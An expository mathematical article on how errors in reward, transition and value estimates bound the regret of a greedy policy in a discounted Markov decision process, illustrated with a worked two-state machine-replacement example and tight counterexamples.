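# How reward, transition and value errors become regret for a greedy policy in a discounted Markov decision process

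## The decision problem, the greedy policy and the three errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents choosing actions over time to collect reward. Many of these agents learn a model that estimates the reward each action brings and the state that follows it. They also use a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state, and take the action that looks best by these estimates. Limited data and computation leave errors in all three estimates, so the agent earns less reward than an optimal one would. This shortfall is its regret. Upper bounds on regret in terms of such errors go back at least to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. Singh and Yee slightly tightened his result and presented it to machine learning researchers in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*.

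### States, actions and values

These bounds apply to a discounted Markov decision process, which Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify by its states, its actions, a transition function P, a reward function r, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) and a distribution over starting states. An agent that takes action a in state s receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

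*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a two-state process small enough to work through by hand. A machine is either good or worn, and at each step its owner keeps or replaces it. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Keeping a good machine earns 1, and the machine becomes worn with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing the machine costs 0.5 in either state and always gives the owner a good one.

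A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An owner who always keeps a worn machine collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + …, which adds up to 2. The optimal value function V*(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single policy, with one fixed action per state, attains it from every state at once. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

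Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s')], with s' drawn from P(· | s, a).

Since V*(s) is the largest of the Q*(s, a), the two definitions combine into the Bellman optimality equation, V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s')] }. For the machine, the solution is V*(good) = 5.345 and V*(worn) = 4.310. Replacing a worn machine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.345 = 4.310, while keeping it for one more step is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.310 = 4.079, which is 0.231 less. The owner should therefore replace a worn machine and keep a good one.

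A Bellman backup evaluates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with any function V in place of V*. One backup of the zero function gives 1 for the good state and 0.2 for the worn state; a second gives 1.54 and 0.40. Each backup multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so repeated backups converge to V*.

### Acting greedily on estimates

An agent that must learn has estimates r̂, P̂ and V̂ where the formula for Q* has r, P and V*. Its estimated action value is

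q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ E[V̂(s')], with s' drawn from P̂(· | s, a),

and the greedy policy π̂ picks, in each state, the action with the highest q̂. Suppose the machine's owner overestimates the reward for keeping a worn machine at 0.3, puts the chance that a good one wears out at 0.4, and uses the value function V̂(good) = 5.2, V̂(worn) = 4.5.

| State and action | r | r̂ | Chance of worn next | Estimated chance | Q* | q̂ |
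|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, keep | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.345 | 5.428 |
| good, replace | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.310 | 4.180 |
| worn, keep | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 4.079 | 4.350 |
| worn, replace | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.310 | 4.180 |

The greedy policy handles the good machine correctly and keeps the worn one, which is a mistake. The regret from state s is

V*(s) − V^π̂(s).

Both terms are calculated with the true rewards and transitions; the estimates only determine which actions π̂ takes. Keeping the machine forever is worth 2 from the worn state and 3.455 from the good one, so the regret is 2.310 from the worn state and 1.890 from the good one. Every estimate used in the decision was off by less than 0.2. Singh and Yee use the same difference as their loss function, and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) call its largest value over states the policy loss.

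### Two quantities that are easy to confuse with regret

In online learning, "regret" usually means a running total. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) defines it over T steps as the sum of V*(s_t) − V^π_t(s_t), where π_t is the policy the learner uses at step t. Each term of that sum is a regret in the sense used here, for one policy at one state. The total depends on how fast the learner improves, and the theory concerns how it grows with time. For example, *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for one exploration scheme that grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 9/10. An owner who never learned and kept a worn machine for 1,000 steps would have a cumulative regret of 2,310, although the regret of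 the policy would still be 2.310.

The other quantity, the error in predicted values, can be large when regret is zero. If the owner knows the true rewards and transitions, only V̂ can be wrong. Replacing a worn machine then looks better than keeping it exactly when −0.5 + 0.9 V̂(good) exceeds 0.2 + 0.9 V̂(worn), which means V̂(good) must exceed V̂(worn) by more than 0.778. A single backup from zero gives values of 1 and 0.2, which differ by 0.8. Both are wrong by more than 4, but the resulting greedy policy is optimal. The values 5.2 and 4.5 are wrong by less than 0.2, but they differ by only 0.7, so the owner keeps the worn machine and the regret is 2.310. The greedy choice depends on differences between estimates, so an error common to all of them cancels. Similarly, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) point out in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* that a model that underestimates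 every policy by the same amount still ranks them perfectly.

### Measuring the errors

The basic bounds measure error in the sup norm, which is the largest absolute error over all states or all state-action pairs. If an estimate is exact in 999 states and off by 5 in one other, its average absolute error is 0.005 but its sup-norm error is 5. The bounds use the worst case because a policy may bring the agent back to the one bad state repeatedly.

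The reward error ε_r is the largest difference between r(s, a) and r̂(s, a). In the table it is 0.1, for keeping a worn machine. The value error ε_V is the largest difference between V̂(s) and V*(s), here |4.5 − 4.310| = 0.19. The action-value error is the largest difference between q̂(s, a) and Q*(s, a). It is 0.271, again for keeping a worn machine, where the reward and value errors have the same sign.

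Transition errors can be measured in several ways, because P(· | s, a) and P̂(· | s, a) are probability distributions. The total variation error δ is the largest amount of next-state probability that the model misplaces in any state-action pair, where the amount misplaced is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a good machine that the owner keeps, the model moves 0.1 of the probability from worn to good, so δ = 0.1. The Wasserstein error ε_W also accounts for how far the probability has to move, so it requires a distance between states. If good and worn are one unit apart, ε_W = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

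The two measures agree here only because there are two states at distance 1. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) compare them on an environment that adds or subtracts c₁ at random and a model that adds or subtracts c₂. If the true and predicted landing points never coincide, total variation is 1 however close they are. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1.02, total variation is therefore 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.02.

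The value function determines which of the two is the better guide, because a transition error affects q̂ only by changing the expected value of the next state. Predicting a state close to the true next state does little harm if neighbouring states have similar values. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the smallest number such that the function's values at any two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. The line 2x has constant 2 and the sine wave has constant 1. For the machine, V* has L* = 5.345 − 4.310 = 1.034 and V̂ has L̂ = 5.2 − 4.5 = 0.7.

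For a function with Lipschitz constant L, a Wasserstein error of ε_W changes the expected next value by at most Lε_W. Discounting this bound and adding the reward error gives the one-step model error e = ε_r + γLε_W. The two errors together can shift one backup of the function by at most e. With L̂ = 0.7, e = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.163.

Without a finite L, the Wasserstein error gives no bound on the error in value, and *Dual-Frontier* (2026) calls the Lipschitz assumption indispensable for this reason. For example, suppose a robot is near a ledge, and the value falls from 10 to 0 at a position of 1.01 metres. If a model predicts that the robot will land at 1.02 metres and it really lands at 1.00, the position is wrong by only 2 centimetres but the value is wrong by 10. V* has a finite Lipschitz constant when rewards and transitions vary smoothly enough from state to state. *Robustness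 to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) states conditions for this in discounted problems.

### How many steps count

A small loss at every step can add up to a large total. If an agent loses 1 at each step for ever, its discounted loss is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This horizon factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and it acts as the effective number of steps in a discounted sum. Suppose instead that rewards are undiscounted and the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. The expected total reward then equals the discounted value, as Agarwal and colleagues note, and the average run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 those after the tenth step carry 35% of the total weight.

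The discounted state distribution records where those steps fall. For a policy π and a starting state it is

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ],

and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Rawat computes it for the optimal policy, starting from a good machine: 0.690 for good and 0.310 for worn. Out of 10 effective steps the owner spends 6.90 with a good machine, earning 1 each time, and 3.10 with a worn one, paying 0.5 each time to replace it, and the total is V*(good) up to rounding.

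If the machine starts in the good state, the mistaken policy from the table has only 1.82 effective steps there and 8.18 in the worn state. Each step in the worn state repeats the same error, which loses 0.231 in value, so the total is 8.18 × 0.231 = 1.89, the regret found earlier. If the machine starts worn, all 10 effective steps repeat the error and the regret is 2.31. The regret would be far smaller if the agent made the error only once, so regret depends both on the size of a policy's mistakes and on the states they lead to.

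### Where the value function comes from

The agent can get V̂ in two ways. In the first, it learns V̂ separately from the model, for example by fitting a neural network to the returns it has observed. The value error is then independent of the reward and transition errors, so V̂ can be poor even when the model is excellent, or the reverse. The owner in the table is in this position.

In the second, the agent computes V̂ by planning, solving the Bellman equation with r̂ and P̂ in place of r and P. If it solves the equation exactly, ε_V comes entirely from the errors in reward and transitions. Solving the owner's model gives V̂(good) = 6.03 and V̂(worn) = 4.93. These values are less accurate, with ε_V = 0.68 instead of 0.19. Yet the greedy policy now replaces the worn machine and has no regret, because both values are too high by similar amounts and the difference between them is nearly correct.

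Rawat ran this second procedure on the machine with transitions estimated from samples and rewards known exactly. The average value error over 200 runs was 0.50 at 25 samples per state-action pair and 0.036 at 5,000. All 1,600 fitted models, across eight sample sizes, produced the optimal policy. This case is favourable because three of the four transitions are deterministic, so sampling gets them exactly right. Only the probability that a good machine wears out could be misestimated.

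Singh and Yee asked whether small errors in a value function could result in arbitrarily bad performance. When the reward and transitions also contain errors, the question becomes how large V*(s) − V^π̂(s) can be in the worst state and process, given only ε_r, ε_V, γ and either δ or ε_W with a Lipschitz constant. For Wasserstein error, the difference is at most 2(e + γε_V)/(1 − γ), which is finite but grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

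## From an error in action values to regret

The greedy policy chooses the action with the highest q̂ in each state, so errors in rewards, transitions and the value function can affect its choices only by changing q̂. We can therefore bound regret using only the error in q̂. If q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action, the regret from any state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The proof bounds the loss from a single greedy decision, then adds up these losses over time.

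### What one decision can lose

In state s, let a* be an optimal action and â the action that π̂ picks. An agent that takes â once and acts optimally afterwards loses Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, â). Adding and subtracting the estimated values splits this loss into three parts:

Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, â) = [Q*(s, a*) − q̂(s, a*)] + [q̂(s, a*) − q̂(s, â)] + [q̂(s, â) − Q*(s, â)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the agent underestimates the optimal action's value, which is at most ε. The second is zero or negative because â has the highest estimated value. The third is the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of â, which is also at most ε. One decision therefore loses at most 2ε, with up to ε from underestimating the optimal action and up to ε from overestimating the chosen one.

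For the worn machine, the owner underestimates the value of replacing it by 0.130 and overestimates the value of keeping it by 0.271. Keeping it looks better by 0.170. The loss from keeping it is 0.130 − 0.170 + 0.271 = 0.231, well below the limit of 2ε = 0.54.

Only the errors for a* and â appear in the split. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) apply this to a single-decision problem, where the agent sees a context, picks an action and collects a reward. The agent's average loss is at most the mean absolute error for the best action plus the mean absolute error for the chosen one. A similar but weaker bound holds with root-mean-square errors. If an estimate is off by 0.5 in a context that occurs 1% of the time and is exact otherwise, its mean absolute error is 0.005 and its root-mean-square error is 0.05. Ayoub and colleagues conclude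 that mean absolute error is the better target for an agent that will act greedily on its estimates.

### Adding the losses over time

Most agents make many decisions, and a bad one may lead to a state where the agent errs again. Write ℓ(s) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π̂(s)) for the one-step loss in state s. The regret from s is this loss plus whatever regret remains at the next state:

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) = ℓ(s) + γ E[V*(s') − V^π̂(s')], with s' drawn from P(· | s, π̂(s)).

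The equation holds because Q*(s, π̂(s)) and V^π̂(s) include the same immediate reward and the same chances for the next state. They differ only in how the agent behaves from then on. Applying the equation to the regret at s', then to the regret at the state after that, and so on gives

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) = E[ ℓ(s₀) + γ ℓ(s₁) + γ² ℓ(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following π̂.

After n steps of expansion, the remaining term is γⁿ times an expected regret, and this product goes to zero as n grows. The sum equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of ℓ under the discounted state distribution d^π̂.

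This is a case of the performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove for any two policies π' and π:

V^π'(s) − V^π(s) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of Q^π(s', a') − V^π(s'), with s' drawn from d^π' and a' from π'.

Here Q^π is the value of taking an action and following π afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues credit the identity to Kakade and Langford but note that several earlier analyses used it implicitly. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) credits an older version, for average reward without discounting, to Cao (1999).

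Exchanging the two policies gives a second exact expression for regret. For a machine that starts in the good state, the optimal policy spends 3.10 effective steps in the worn state. An owner who otherwise keeps the worn machine forever would gain 0.609 by replacing it once, so the regret is again 3.10 × 0.609 = 1.89. The sum of the losses ℓ is more useful for this proof because each loss is measured in Q*, and ε is the error relative to Q*.

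Since ℓ is at most 2ε in every state, its average is also at most 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent may lose up to 2ε at each of its effective steps. For the machine, the bound is 5.41 and the regret from the worn state is 2.31.

Replacing ℓ(s) by 2ε everywhere discards information about which states the agent visits. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) keeps this information for undiscounted problems that end when the agent reaches a goal. Its bound adds up the errors at the states along the agent's path, so a large error in a state that the agent never enters adds nothing to the bound. The MIT lecture note *Value Function Approximation and Policy Performance* (2004) illustrates the same point with a queue that rarely grows long. A straight-line approximation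 fitted to minimise the largest error may be poor at the short lengths where the queue spends nearly all its time. A line that fits the short lengths well may give a better policy, although its largest error is much greater.

### Errors in the value function and the rewards

Suppose the agent knows the rewards and transitions exactly, so that only V̂ is wrong. Then

q̂(s, a) − Q*(s, a) = γ E[V̂(s') − V*(s')],

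which is at most γε_V in size. Putting ε = γε_V into the bound gives Singh and Yee's theorem:

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γε_V/(1 − γ).

The extra γ is there because V̂ describes the next state, one step in the future. If the agent's reward estimates are also wrong, by up to ε_r, the action-value error is at most ε_r + γε_V, and the bound becomes

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ (2γε_V + 2ε_r)/(1 − γ).

The reward error is not multiplied by γ because the reward is immediate. Transition errors also contribute to ε, by an amount that depends on how much the value function varies between states.

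With an exact model and the values 5.2 and 4.5, the machine's owner has ε_V ≈ 0.190, so the bound is 18ε_V ≈ 3.41, while the regret is 2.31. Overestimating the reward for keeping a worn machine by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2 × 10 = 2, to 5.41. This total matches the earlier figure because the reward and value errors are largest at the same action and have the same sign there.

Singh and Yee prove the theorem without the performance difference identity. They take the state with the largest regret and call that regret M. The one-step loss there is at most 2γε_V, and the expected regret at the next state cannot exceed M, so M ≤ 2γε_V + γM. Solving for M gives the theorem. This argument hardly depends on the agent maximising an expected value. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses the same steps to get the same bound for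 agents that evaluate the next state with a risk measure, such as one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extends the analysis to agents that plan for the worst outcome.

A similar bound holds when the agent estimates the value of a policy π instead of V*. If V̂ is within ε_V of V^π, the greedy policy can be worse than π by at most 2γε_V/(1 − γ), a guarantee that Kakade and Langford quote from the earlier literature. Singh and Yee's theorem is the special case where π is optimal. For any other π, the guarantee limits how much one round of approximate policy improvement can lower the policy's value.

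Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small discounted loss can fail completely at the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ is 0.9. The optimal value is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so an agent that never reaches the goal has a regret of only about 0.005.

### The origin of the theorem

Singh and Yee tightened a result from Bertsekas's textbook (item 14(c), page 236). Their bound is smaller by a factor of γ, so the earlier one is 2ε_V/(1 − γ). This makes theirs 10% smaller at γ = 0.9 and 1% smaller at γ = 0.99. The older form is still used, for instance in the MIT note. Singh and Yee also extend the result to reward errors and give a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values directly and needs no model.

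Porteus's *Some Bounds for Discounted Sequential Decision Processes* (1971) derives bounds on the optimal value function. Singh and Yee cite it only for a way to bound ε_V, which nobody can calculate without knowing V*. They credit Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird with raising this objection. To answer it, they replace ε_V with a multiple of the Bellman residual, which an agent can compute. Williams and Baird derived tighter bounds of this kind and wrote a 1994 paper titled *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*.

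### A process that attains the bound

A process with two states shows that no bound smaller than 2γε_V/(1 − γ) can hold for all processes. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* remark that this bound is quite likely loose, which is true for many individual processes.

In state x the agent can leave for free or stay at a cost of c. Leaving takes it to state y, where it remains and earns nothing. The optimal policy leaves at once, so V*(x) = V*(y) = 0. Now let V̂ be too high by ε_V in x and too low by ε_V in y. The estimated action values are

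q̂(x, stay) = −c + γε_V and q̂(x, leave) = −γε_V.

Staying looks better whenever c is less than 2γε_V. The agent then stays in x forever, losing c at every step, because its estimates never change. Its regret is c/(1 − γ), which approaches 2γε_V/(1 − γ) as c approaches 2γε_V. If c equals 2γε_V, the two actions tie, and an agent that breaks the tie by staying attains the bound exactly.

The following numbers are for ε_V = 1.

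| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying, c | 1.79 | 1.97 |
| q̂ for staying | −0.89 | −0.98 |
| q̂ for leaving | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Regret from x | 17.9 | 197 |
| Bound | 18 | 198 |

The loss per step hardly changes between the columns. Nearly all the growth in regret comes from the agent incurring that loss over 100 effective steps instead of 10. If the suboptimal action led instead to a third state, also overestimated by 1, with no further decisions or losses, the agent would still choose that action but would incur the loss only once. The regret at γ = 0.99 would then be 1.97.

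The same example can include reward errors. If the agent overestimates the reward for staying by ε_r and underestimates the reward for leaving by ε_r, it will stay whenever the penalty for staying is below 2γε_V + 2ε_r per step. With ε_r = 0.1, ε_V = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 2 per step, and the regret approaches 20, as the extended bound allows.

An error in action values can cause the same regret in a process with a single state. Suppose one action has reward 0, the other has a reward slightly above −2ε, and both lead back to the same state. An agent that underestimates the first action by ε and overestimates the second by ε will always choose the second, and its regret approaches 2ε/(1 − γ) as the second reward approaches −2ε. A University of Washington problem set includes an exercise to find an example that loses ε/(1 − γ) in every state, half of the upper bound, with a hint that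 two states and two actions are enough. By contrast, an agent with an exact model and only one state still chooses the better action when V̂ is wrong, because the error shifts its estimates of both actions by the same amount.

A similar trap occurs in algorithms that compute V̂ by repeated approximate backups. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a chain of states in which the agent can move to the next state without penalty or stay, and moving is always optimal. Backup errors can produce a tie in one state, and a greedy agent may then stay there forever. This example attains a different and larger bound, which applies when the algorithm makes a new error at every iteration.

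### Errors that cancel

In the proof, the one-step loss is at most the error q̂ − Q* for the chosen action minus the same error for the optimal action. Adding an amount b(s), which may vary by state, to every estimated action value in state s changes both errors equally, so their difference stays the same. For example, if the owner overestimated the reward for both actions on a worn machine by 5, the choice between them would not change as long as V̂ stayed fixed. An owner who computed V̂ from the inflated rewards would overvalue worn machines, and that could affect the decision to keep or replace a good one.

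The largest difference between the errors for two actions in the same state can therefore replace the 2ε in the bound. For the worn machine, the errors are +0.271 and −0.130, a difference of 0.401, whereas 2ε is 0.54.

For V̂ the offset has to be the same in every state. Adding a constant k to V̂ raises every q̂ by γk, because the next-state probabilities add up to one, and the greedy policy does not change. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) relies on this fact when it shifts a value function by a constant and notes that the algorithm still generates the same sequence of policies. The proof of the regret bound can use the same freedom. If the errors V̂(s) − V*(s) range from m to M, subtracting the midpoint (m + M)/2 from V̂ leaves a largest error of (M − m)/2. This is half the span of V̂ − V*, and it can replace ε_V in the theorem:

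V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ γ × span(V̂ − V*)/(1 − γ).

The span bound can be much smaller than the original. With an exact model, one backup from zero gives the machine values of 1 and 0.2, which are too low by 4.345 and 4.110. The original bound is 18 × 4.345 = 78.2, although the greedy policy is optimal. The span of the errors is only 0.234, so the span bound is 9 × 0.234 = 2.11. For the values 5.2 and 4.5, the errors are −0.145 and +0.190. Most of this error is a difference between the two states, so the bound falls only from 3.41 to 3.01. In the example with states x and y, the errors are +ε_V and −ε_V. Their span is 2ε_V, so the two bounds are equal and the example attains both.

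The bound is also smaller when all the errors have the same sign. If V̂ never underestimates V* and overestimates it by at most ε_V, the span is at most ε_V, and the bound is half as large as Singh and Yee's. The MIT note also removes the factor of 2, under the stricter condition that V̂ is at least as high as its own Bellman backup in every state. But its bound uses the average overestimate under d^π̂ instead of the largest one, so the expected regret is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that average.

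### Actions that are only nearly the best

So far the agent has always found the action with the highest q̂. With a continuous range of actions, or a very large number of them, it may have to settle for one that comes close. Suppose the estimated value of its action is always within ζ of the highest. In the split of the one-step loss, the second bracket can then be as large as ζ instead of zero. The loss is at most 2ε + ζ, and the regret is at most

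(2ε + ζ)/(1 − γ).

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove this for an exact model, where the bound is (2γε_V + ζ)/(1 − γ). The term ζ has no factor of γ because it is the agent's shortfall in the current decision, whereas ε_V is an error in the estimated value of the next state.

Sampling can also cause such shortfalls. If an action can lead to very many states, the agent may be unable to calculate the expected value of V̂ exactly. The MIT note suggests averaging V̂ over a sample of next states instead. If every sampled action value is within 0.05 of q̂, the agent may underestimate the best action by 0.05 and overestimate another by 0.05, so ζ = 0.1. That adds 1 to the bound on regret at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

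These figures assume that the agent falls short by the full ζ at every step. If it does so on only a tenth of its discounted steps and finds the best action on the others, the extra term falls to a tenth of ζ/(1 − γ), by the performance difference identity. The agent in state x shows that the full term is sometimes necessary. With ε_V = 1, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.2, staying looks worse by 0.2 when it loses 2 in reward per step, so the agent may still stay. If it always does, its regret is 20, which equals the bound.

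## Combining reward, transition and value errors in one bound

The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) holds whichever estimates cause the action-value error ε. A bound in terms of the separate errors in rewards, transitions and values only requires the largest ε that they can produce together, and the result is

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2(ε_r + γL*ε_W + γε_V)/(1 − γ).

The inequality holds however the agent obtained V̂. It is most useful when the agent learned V̂ separately from the model.

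### Splitting the action-value error

Let PV be the expected value of a function V at the next state under the true transitions, and let P̂V be its expected value under the model. For a given state and action, the error in the agent's estimate is

Q* − q̂ = (r − r̂) + γ(PV* − P̂V̂).

The second bracket mixes two mistakes, since the agent uses the wrong value function and also the wrong next states. Adding and subtracting P̂V* separates them:

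Q* − q̂ = (r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)V* + γP̂(V* − V̂).

The term γ(P − P̂)V* is the error the model would cause if the agent knew V* exactly. The term γP̂(V* − V̂) is the discounted average error of V̂ over the next states the model predicts.

The reward term is at most ε_r in size. The value term is at most γε_V, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest one. To bound the transition term, we can draw true and predicted next states in pairs, with each state following its own distribution. The difference between PV* and P̂V* is then the average difference in V* within a pair, which is at most L* times the average distance within a pair. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such average distance over all ways of forming the pairs, so the transition term is at most γL*ε_W. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* states this inequality as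 a lemma for any Lipschitz function.

For a good machine that the owner keeps, the best pairing matches the true and predicted states in 90% of the draws. In the other 10%, it pairs a worn machine with a good one, which gives the ε_W of 0.1 found earlier.

Adding the three limits gives ε ≤ ε_r + γL*ε_W + γε_V, and substituting this into 2ε/(1 − γ) gives the bound. The 2ε/(1 − γ) result is a corollary in Singh and Yee's paper, but the paper's definition of the loss mistakenly subtracts the estimated value of the chosen action instead of the true value of the policy. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) point this out in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* and confirm that the proof does bound the regret. They trace bounds on the loss from an inaccurate model back at least to a 1978 paper by Whitt, and remark that later researchers rediscovered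 Whitt's results several times.

The following table splits the owner's errors from the original example.

| State and action | r − r̂ | γ(P − P̂)V* | γP̂(V* − V̂) | Q* − q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, keep | 0 | −0.093 | 0.010 | −0.083 |
| good, replace | 0 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| worn, keep | −0.1 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.271 |
| worn, replace | 0 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The combined bound adds the largest possible size of each term, 0.1 + 0.093 + 0.171 = 0.364, and limits the regret to 7.28. The true action-value error is 0.271, which gives the earlier figure of 5.41. The combined bound is larger because the reward and value errors are largest for keeping a worn machine, where the model's transitions are exact. An owner who knew the reward and transition errors for each state and action could add the terms for each pair before taking the maximum, which would bring the bound back to 5.41.

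### One horizon factor, and two factors of γ

All three errors share a single factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the agent uses each estimate once per decision. It takes one estimated reward, predicts one step ahead and applies V̂ to the result. V̂ accounts for everything after that step, so the model's errors don't compound, and the only horizon factor comes from repeated decisions.

If the agent computes V̂ by planning in the model, errors in r̂ and P̂ also affect V̂. A theorem in the same paper on robustness shows that the optimal values in the model can differ from V* by as much as (ε_r + γL*ε_W)/(1 − γ), so ε_V can contain its own factor of 1/(1 − γ).

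Like the value error, the transition error is multiplied by γ because it affects only the agent's estimate of rewards from the next step onwards. At γ = 0 the bound becomes 2ε_r, because an agent that maximizes only the immediate reward does not use P̂ or V̂.

The errors share a horizon factor, but the value error is harder to keep small than the reward error because values can span a much larger range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values can be as high as 100. An error of 1% of the range is then 0.01 for a reward, which adds 2 to the bound, and 1 for V̂, which adds 198. Since no policy can lose more than 100 in such a process, the bound gives no useful guarantee for a value function that is accurate to 1% of its range.

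### Using the Lipschitz constant of V̂

Adding and subtracting PV̂ in place of P̂V* gives a different split of the same error:

Q* − q̂ = (r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V* − V̂).

The transition error now acts on V̂, so the same argument gives the same bound with L̂ in place of L*. Both bounds are valid, so the agent's regret is at most the smaller one. For the machine, L̂ is 0.7 and L* is 1.034, so switching to L̂ lowers the bound from 7.28 to 6.67.

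V̂ can also be much rougher than V*. Suppose a neural network's estimates are within 0.01 of V* everywhere but differ by 0.02 between two states a millimetre apart. L̂ is then at least 20 per metre. If L* is 1 per metre and the model's predicted next state is off by 5 centimetres, the transition term is 0.045 with L* and at least 0.9 with L̂.

Making V̂ smoother reduces L̂ but must eventually increase ε_V. The values of V* at two states a distance d apart can differ by at most L̂d + 2ε_V, because V̂ changes by at most L̂d between them and may be wrong by up to ε_V at each state. If V* differs by 10 between two states 0.1 apart, a V̂ with L̂ = 20 must be wrong by at least 4 at one of them.

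An agent can find L̂ from V̂, but L* belongs to an unknown function. The two splits also require V̂ to be accurate in different places, because the split with L̂ averages the error of V̂ over the true next states, while the split with L* averages it over the predicted ones. *Dual-Frontier* uses the L̂ form to compare the true value of a fixed policy with its value in a model. The remaining term involves only true transitions, so applying the split repeatedly gives an average of the model's errors over the states that the policy actually visits.

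*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the learned value function is Lipschitz. It chooses an agent's training tasks by estimating the agent's regret on each one, and argues that an estimate based on value errors alone misses the effect of wrong transitions. It bounds this effect by the product of L̂, a constant and the model's training loss. The constant must be large enough that the distance between any two states is at most the constant times the loss. For squared error, the paper's example of a loss, no constant is large enough when states can be arbitrarily close. A distance of 0.01 has a squared error of 0.0001, which is 100 times smaller, and the ratio keeps growing as the distance shrinks. The square root of the average squared error would work, because the average distance never exceeds it.

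The transition term helped in their experiments. After 10,000 updates, agents trained with the full method solved an average of 70% of attempts at 12 unfamiliar mazes, compared with 40% for agents trained without the term. This supports including transition errors in an estimate of regret, but it does not test the bound itself.

### The same bound with total variation error

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that needs no distance between states. They study robots that plan with simplified models, and they state the theorem for costs, which the agent minimises. Suppose that every estimated cost is within α of the true one and that V̂ is within ε_V of V*. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most α. Then the regret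 is at most

2(γε_V + α + γα(V_max − V_min)/2)/(1 − γ),

where V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest values of V*.

Subtracting a constant from V* leaves (P − P̂)V* unchanged, so the midpoint argument used earlier for errors in V̂ also applies to V*. The size of (P − P̂)V* is therefore at most half the span of V* times the sum of the absolute probability errors. That sum is twice the total variation error δ, so the transition term is γδ × span(V*), which replaces γL*ε_W in the combined bound.

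The proof in Bhardwaj and colleagues starts from the fact that, under the estimates, the chosen action looks at least as good as the optimal one. It first replaces V̂ with V* while keeping the model's transitions, which adds 2γε_V to the bound. It then replaces the estimated costs with the true ones, which adds 2α. It replaces P̂ with P last, so the transition error acts on V*. If the proof replaced the transitions first, the bound would instead contain the span of V̂, which an agent can calculate. The paper also extends the result to agents that plan several steps ahead.

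Using one α for both reward and transition errors keeps the formula short but can loosen the bound. For the machine, the largest reward error is 0.1 and the absolute probability errors add up to 0.2, so α must be 0.2 and the bound is 9.28. With separate symbols it is 7.28, the same as the Wasserstein version. The shared symbol also makes the theorem depend on the choice of units, because measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies the reward error by 100 but leaves the probability error unchanged.

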